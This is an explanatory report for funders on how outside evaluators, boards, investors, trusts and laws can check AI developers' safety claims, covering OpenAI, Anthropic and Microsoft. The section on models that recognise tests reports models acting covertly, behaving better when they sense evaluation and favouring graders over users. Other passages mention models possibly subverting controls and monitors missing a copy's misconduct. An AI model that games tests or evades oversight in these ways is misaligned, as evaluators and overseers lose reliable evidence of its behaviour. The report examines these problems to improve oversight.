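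A promise that a developer can revise becomes less reliable as it becomes harder to keep, but a funder can still learn from the revisions. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of its policy versions. In an afternoon, a funder could use them to see which commitments were removed or made conditional, and how soon before the commitments would have applied each change was made.

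## What can outside evaluators see inside AI developers today?

Checking whether a developer has kept its promises usually requires seeing records that only the developer holds. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments of AI relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that shared more did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. They also had a lot of influence over when an assessment happened, what it covered and what was published.

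Access has improved considerably since then. Staff from METR now work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside organisations. How much a funder gains depends on what these evaluators see, what they can publish and how long the developer lets them stay.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels.

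At level 1, an auditor examines a particular AI system for a fixed period. It sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company supplies. At level 2, it examines both the system and the company, including how managers make safety decisions. It sees more records and depends less on the company's statements. At level 3, it would assess every relevant system, process and risk, and accept much less without checking. At level 4, it would check continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

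Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its staff do with unreleased models. Auditors at the four levels might check this as follows.

| Level | How the auditor might check the claim | What it would still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Try the monitor on examples of misconduct and read its documentation | That the monitor runs wherever the documentation says |
| 2 | Compare the monitor's logs with the company's list of internal tools, and interview engineers | That the list is complete and the logs are genuine |
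| 3 | Build its own list from computing and network records | That nobody has gone to great lengths to falsify those records |
| 4 | Check continuously, by methods that even a dishonest company couldn't fool | Very little |

Level 1 was the highest level anyone in AI had reached by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all advanced developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible, and asked philanthropists, governments and developers to pay for research that might make them feasible. A foundation that funded this research would also help every later funder.

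A developer that advertises an "independent audit" may mean an audit at any of these levels. Even an excellent level 1 audit can provide almost no evidence about how the company behaves.

### Outputs, internals and records

In the simplest form of access, an evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and studies its outputs. This is enough to test a claim about what a public model refuses to do. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered deception and hacking, among other things. Some evaluators also get the model without its filters, or its raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering.

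An evaluator can underestimate a model by testing it without a harness, the software that lets the model in an AI agent use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Access to internals covers the model's weights and the activity inside the network as it runs. Evaluators can retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, or look for signs that it is concealing something. They can also compare checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, to see when an unwanted behavior appeared. This access helps evaluators check claims about what a model can do or tends to do.

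Checking claims about conduct, resources and governance requires company records and interviews with staff. Questioning GPT-4 could not have shown whether OpenAI's safety team received the 20% of computing power it was promised. Checking a conditional promise may require testing the model as well as examining records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses some of the worst dangers. A developer's staff may use a model internally long before its release, and the risk then depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face that arose too early in development for tests of the final version to have caught it. Apollo hopes to do more embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in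 the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

Evaluators can also find ordinary mistakes in a developer's records. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey had too few participants and badly framed questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

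Wider access creates a security risk, since anyone who holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. This risk is a good reason for developers to make evaluators work on site, on company equipment, though that arrangement also gives the developer control of the tools.

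### Checking a developer against its own policy

In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. For each commitment in the framework, the reviewer would ask for the relevant records and report whether the developer had met it. For example, if a framework promises a risk assessment before each major release, the reviewer could compare the assessment and release dates.

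*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* predicts that such reviews will make developers more likely to comply with their frameworks and will reassure outsiders. The main drawbacks it lists are leaks, cost and damage to the developer's reputation. The paper sets out six choices in designing a review: who reviews, which sources they use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect the developer's decisions, and when the review happens. For each choice, it suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version.

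Disclosure of a review's findings probably matters most to a funder, because a developer could commission a thorough review, show it only to managers, and still truthfully announce that an outsider had reviewed its compliance. Anthropic promised in its May 2025 policy to have an outsider review its main procedural commitments about once a year, so a funder could ask to see the findings.

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A developer that fails several requirements of an ambitious framework may therefore be safer than one that can easily meet an undemanding one.

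Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risk directly and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the developer and the evaluator.

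She seems right about claims that a risk is low. But compliance reviews would still suit specific promises with dates attached, and the history of AI developers' commitments suggests that someone should check whether they are kept.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR more access in stages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report. For its March 2026 review of a later report, METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

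Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework has required outside review of its risk reports, but only in some circumstances. The framework promises reviewers a version with few or no redactions. How much a reader can rely on a review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would probably never have known it existed.

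The newer terms are better. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR can disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its conclusions depend on the missing material.

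Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's first reports under these terms, in November, gave an idea of what a funder can expect. METR could state its main conclusions freely. Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who read only the conclusions might therefore think the matter more settled than METR did.

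The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the August report described AI as accelerating Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Since Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling, "just under two" would have told readers much more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only readers of the private report could see how much it left out.

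Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR had already disclosed those ties and that it shares a building with some developers' staff. It has contradicted Anthropic, most recently over whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But nobody knows how METR would behave if a harsh report put its access at risk.

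Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat flattering, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

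On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same employee-level access that Anthropic had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot OpenAI announced in November as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the chosen evaluators, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

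OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job:

- Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It sets its own priorities within that run.
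- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good at catching deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

A funder would get the most from the first three. This is how their terms compare with those at Anthropic.

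| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What they can publish | What the developer can hold back | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, on older terms | The internal version of the report | A review, unless Anthropic vetoes it | Anything | When the review is finished |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Findings, with no veto | Material that Anthropic places in agreed categories | Ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw access |
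| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | After four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Findings on that run | Confidential information | When the agreed phase is finished |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | After six weeks |

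No law requires any of these arrangements, so either company could simply decline to renew them.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish anything about it. This is a serious restriction, because many employees reportedly worry most about internal-only models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A funder with a contact on that committee could at least ask whether the unpublished findings changed its view.

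Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could refuse to confirm an embarrassing fact, but Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will similarly publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. These disclosures may be among the most useful reading for a funder, because they show what the developer didn't want outsiders to examine.

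OpenAI can also ask evaluators to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a funder might make a decision in the meantime without knowing about the problem.

Even so, outside reviews at OpenAI have produced unwelcome results. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another such review. He considers the four evaluators credible and the arrangement a real step forward, but a retreat from what Altman promised.

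### What governments require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement puts dates on a voluntary accord they signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. By the end of December, each company should also have an internal team monitoring model safety and have announced a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

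These commitments don't set a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and still have no findings to show for years. When a developer announces its auditor, a funder should ask for the scope and the date of the first report.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new advanced model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. Neither SB 53 nor the state's newer law on verifiers requires developers to use outside evaluators. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

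New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. It doesn't require an audit either. Of the three states, only Illinois will require one, starting in 2028.

In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety chapter calls for independent external evaluators as well as internal tests. Companies can go without the external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. They send their full risk reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Meta declined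 to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The industry also plans a standards body. Until that body issues rules, the nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. That would make it easier for a funder to compare evaluations, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

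### What a funder will be able to read

Most funders will see only what the public sees. Developers' own frameworks and risk reports are already public, usually with redactions, and METR publishes its risk assessments of Anthropic. Transluce's report should be public in early 2027, followed somewhat later by two from Apollo. One of Apollo's reports is on whether training encourages models to subvert controls, and the other is on tests, internal use and whether anyone would notice such subversion.

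Funders generally won't see transcripts, computing logs, unredacted reports or board papers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to everyone else. A venture fund with a board seat might therefore see much more than a foundation that gave the same amount.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader can check most of the report's reasoning. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is missing most of the best evidence, so the reader mainly has to decide whether to trust METR.

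### Too few people and too little time

Anthropic's search for security incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts. If METR's six staff there each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would need about 670 working years to finish. Even the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged would take nearly 13 years. Evaluators therefore have to rely on samples or use AI to search the transcripts.

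Random samples easily miss rare events. If a model does something dangerous in one transcript out of a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, an evaluator would need about three million transcripts. A targeted search does much better, but only for the kinds of misconduct someone thought to look for. An evaluator who uses the developer's own model to search must also consider whether that model would overlook misconduct by a copy of itself.

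Short visits make it harder for outside evaluators to see inside AI developers. METR's early 2026 exercise lasted four weeks and covered four companies, and Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI. Evaluators can spend much of that time learning how a company's systems work.

There are also few qualified evaluators, and developers keep choosing the same ones. METR has assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This helps METR compare them, but a blind spot in its methods could affect the reviews of all four.

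### Findings that go out of date

Developers constantly change their models, filters and internal tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automated monitoring of what changes quickly.

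Outside evaluators do not yet publish their findings that promptly. METR finished its early 2026 assessment on March 16 and published the report on May 19, nine weeks later. The August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, and METR published its review of that report on November 5, 16 weeks after that date. A funder who read the review that day learned about the risk from models that Anthropic may already have replaced.

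Such delays matter less for claims about governance than for claims about a model's behaviour, because a company's charter rarely changes in 16 weeks.

### Models that recognise tests

Leading models could already distinguish tests from ordinary use fairly well in 2025, which makes good test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Evaluators would see it misbehave in only 0.2% of tests, a tenth of the true rate.

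There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. It cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. In later work, they found that as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed likely to reward over what the user had asked for.

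One outside evaluation has already failed to reach a conclusion because the model recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes Apollo's tests of an early version. Apollo found no flagrant misconduct, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. This happened so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work.

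Access to a model's internals can help evaluators check whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic has experimented with suppressing the internal activity that seems to represent "this is a test". In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this sometimes increased misbehaviour. Reading the chain of thought also helps, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

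Transcripts of ordinary work avoid much of the problem, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, which requires access to company records. When a developer cites an outside evaluation as evidence that its model behaves well, a funder should ask whether the evaluators saw any records of real use or only ran tests.

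## What rights have backers of OpenAI and Anthropic had, and what did they learn?

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. A funder can sometimes bargain for more, because a developer that needs money may offer a board seat, a say over releases or a right to see records. Backers of OpenAI and Anthropic have had each of these rights at various times, but the people holding them often learned about problems late or by accident.

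### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose backers had pledged $1 billion, and the foundation expected its money to matter less than the partnership. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where the foundation hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

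A director can read budgets and contracts, question managers and vote, which is more than any evaluator can do. But directors owe loyalty to the organisation they govern and must keep its confidences. Karnofsky could use what he learned when voting on OpenAI's board, but he couldn't freely pass it to colleagues deciding on the foundation's other grants.

The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was frank, but these ties meant that the funder's representative was close to people he was supposed to oversee. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

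During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of whether his seat changed these or any other decisions. The board's minutes might show how he voted, but they wouldn't show what OpenAI would have done without him. Critics argue that the grant gave money and credibility to an organisation that then sped up the race to build advanced AI. A defender could reply that OpenAI would have grown anyway, and that the foundation at least had someone cautious on the board.

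### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

By 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company's business and could dismiss its chief executive. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

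In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

According to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Without her request, the directors might have relied on a false statement. The discrepancy doesn't show whether Altman lied or was misinformed.

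OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited this conclusion in his reply to Toner.

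The two accounts can both be true, because directors can stop trusting an executive who gives them unreliable information about safety processes without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. But OpenAI never released the full findings, so a funder can't check what the lawyers concluded about the three additions to GPT-4. According to Fortune (2026), former directors later testified in court that they had been misled.

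These directors had stronger formal powers than almost any funder could negotiate, but they still depended on the chief executive for information. When they used their main power, the staff and the largest investor made their decision unworkable.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It got a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue, but no seat on the board. It found out about the board's dismissal of Altman only minutes before the public did. Afterwards it got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

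Microsoft had a say over OpenAI's releases through a Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly. The board had members from both and was supposed to approve the most capable models before deployment. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

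In this case, the funder itself bypassed the safety check. Hagey reported that OpenAI's independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting where management had not mentioned it. A committee that approves releases can review only the models submitted to it, so a funder with a seat on one would also want a list of every deployment, including small trials.

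The other check concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Under the original deal, Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have gained a great deal of money by declaring that it had reached AGI, and no one outside the company would have judged whether that was true.

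In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Some of Microsoft's research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the panel's verdict. The companies' announcement didn't name the experts or the test they would apply. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal so that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieved. That removed much of the panel's financial importance.

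Microsoft insisted on outside verification when billions of dollars depended on a claim about what OpenAI's AI could do. Neither company has announced a similar arrangement for OpenAI's safety claims. Funders can apparently get an independent check written into a contract, at least if they are as large as Microsoft and the claim affects their returns.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his money for a charity and then used the charity to build a business that enriched them. By the time of the trial, his main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he wanted the gains returned to the non-profit.

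OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts had carried no such conditions and that he had supported a for-profit arm, provided he could control it. It also said that Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, was trying to harm a competitor.

The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, finding that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

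Donors generally have weak legal rights. In the United States, a donor who made an unrestricted gift usually can't sue over how a charity spends it, because enforcement is the state attorney general's job. Musk got further than most donors in his suit against OpenAI, but he lost because he sued too late. The period for suing generally starts when a donor learns of the problem or should have learned of it, so a funder who hears a worrying rumour and does nothing may lose the claim. A letter stating the conditions of the gift would also have been much better evidence than a decade-old email exchange.

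Still, the lawsuit made public passages from Brockman's diary, sworn testimony from former directors and private emails. Musk's donations had given him no right to any of that.

### What two attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power that Musk lacked. OpenAI needed both to let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. They negotiated with OpenAI for over a year and announced their terms in October 2025.

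The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

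These powers are much stronger than any donor obtained. But when the deal took effect, the two boards had almost the same members, and the attorneys general required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both may find it hard to tell the company to give up revenue. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever stopped or delayed a release unless the committee discloses it or an attorney general asks.

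The terms may not last either. One person interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure caused trouble with a stock offering and the company went back to the attorneys general to have the agreement changed. A donor can write to an attorney general about such a change but has no vote on it.

### Anthropic's early investors

Several of Anthropic's first investors cared about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds safety research, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

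Most of Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million in 2022, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, months before it collapsed. Dario Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to sell Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. The decision worked out well, but it shows how freely a sought-after developer can choose which investors get a say.

Larger investors did not get stronger rights. By early 2025 Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer, according to court documents that the *New York Times* obtained. Amazon had invested $8 billion without getting a board seat.

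### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that directors are also often paid in stock, which gives them a personal reason to favour shareholders. Anthropic set up the trust to choose some directors without that pressure. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect a number of directors that increases over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers.

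The same account disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The critic then bought a copy of the company's charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the charter contained the voting thresholds for changing the trust but little else that was new. The critic remained concerned but was slightly reassured to find nothing worse.

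Any funder can do the same, since Delaware charters are public. Agreements among investors are usually private, though.

Directors appointed by Anthropic's trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority by September 2027. The trust's appointees were therefore not a majority for most of Anthropic's history, including when the company decided in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment.

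*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be excellent at spotting a conflict of interest, but they would probably need outside advice to judge whether a test result justified delaying a model.

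Anthropic's trustees couldn't order the company to delay a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the company's prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise, and they can replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the managers. That may take too long if the dispute is about a model due for release next week.

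### Who votes at Anthropic now?

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
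| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class F gives the seven founders control that doesn't depend on their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the controlling vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days.

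After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms would hinder hostile takeovers, but would also make it harder for public shareholders to replace directors who had neglected safety.

The same report names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, want corporate law to require such a committee at AI start-ups. A committee gives a funder someone to question, but its name doesn't show what its members read or whether it can delay a release.

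Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust chooses most of its directors. Such companies don't need a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, according to a Harvard Law paper described in Fortune, but before the stock offering a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. The trust would therefore have risked being abolished if it angered them.

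If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, the offering moved that power to the founders and employees jointly. Employees would exercise their part through Class E, which Anthropic restricts to limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some issues. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections.

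How much the change helps a safety-minded funder depends on the employees. Some joined because of the company's mission, and employees know far more about its models than outside investors do, but they also own shares. Suppose the trust replaced several directors to stop a release that would add 10% to the share price. An employee with $5 million in stock would have $500,000 at stake in the vote. They might still side with the trust, but a funder shouldn't assume they would.

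The trust faces less pressure from Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares have no votes, and from public shareholders, whom the founders can outvote. Both groups can still sell their shares. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing power, which gives them influence outside the charter.

### What the stock offering adds

Anthropic (2026) announced that it priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day and closed at just over $97, up 17%, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). CBS News called the sale a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

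Buyers gained some protection against false statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The error or omission must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have cared about it. Buyers don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably, so the banks have a reason to ask hard questions before the sale.

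Suppose the prospectus contained a false statement about Anthropic's security, and the truth brought the share price down from $97 to $60. Someone who had paid $83 could claim up to $23 a share under Section 11. If all 980 million shares in the offering qualified, claims would total about $22.5 billion. But if the truth about the same false statement brought the price down only to $85, that buyer would have no claim under Section 11, because the shares would still be worth more than $83.

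Courts usually dismiss claims over vague phrases such as a "commitment to safety", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Opinions are riskier for the company. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if it omits facts about its basis. If a prospectus said that managers believed their safeguards were adequate, but didn't mention that their own testers had concluded otherwise, buyers might have a case.

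A prospectus also lists risk factors, or warnings about what could go wrong. Anthropic's include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers write risk factors mainly so that investors can't later say that nobody warned them, rather than to give a candid assessment of safety. The accountants who signed the audit report in the prospectus examined the financial statements and did not assess the models.

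Risk factors contain a little information about safety, because companies can get into legal trouble for describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, partly because the company had warned of possible privacy problems without revealing that it had already found a serious one. A funder could compare a developer's risk factors with the incidents it has disclosed and look for any that the risk factors describe only as possibilities.

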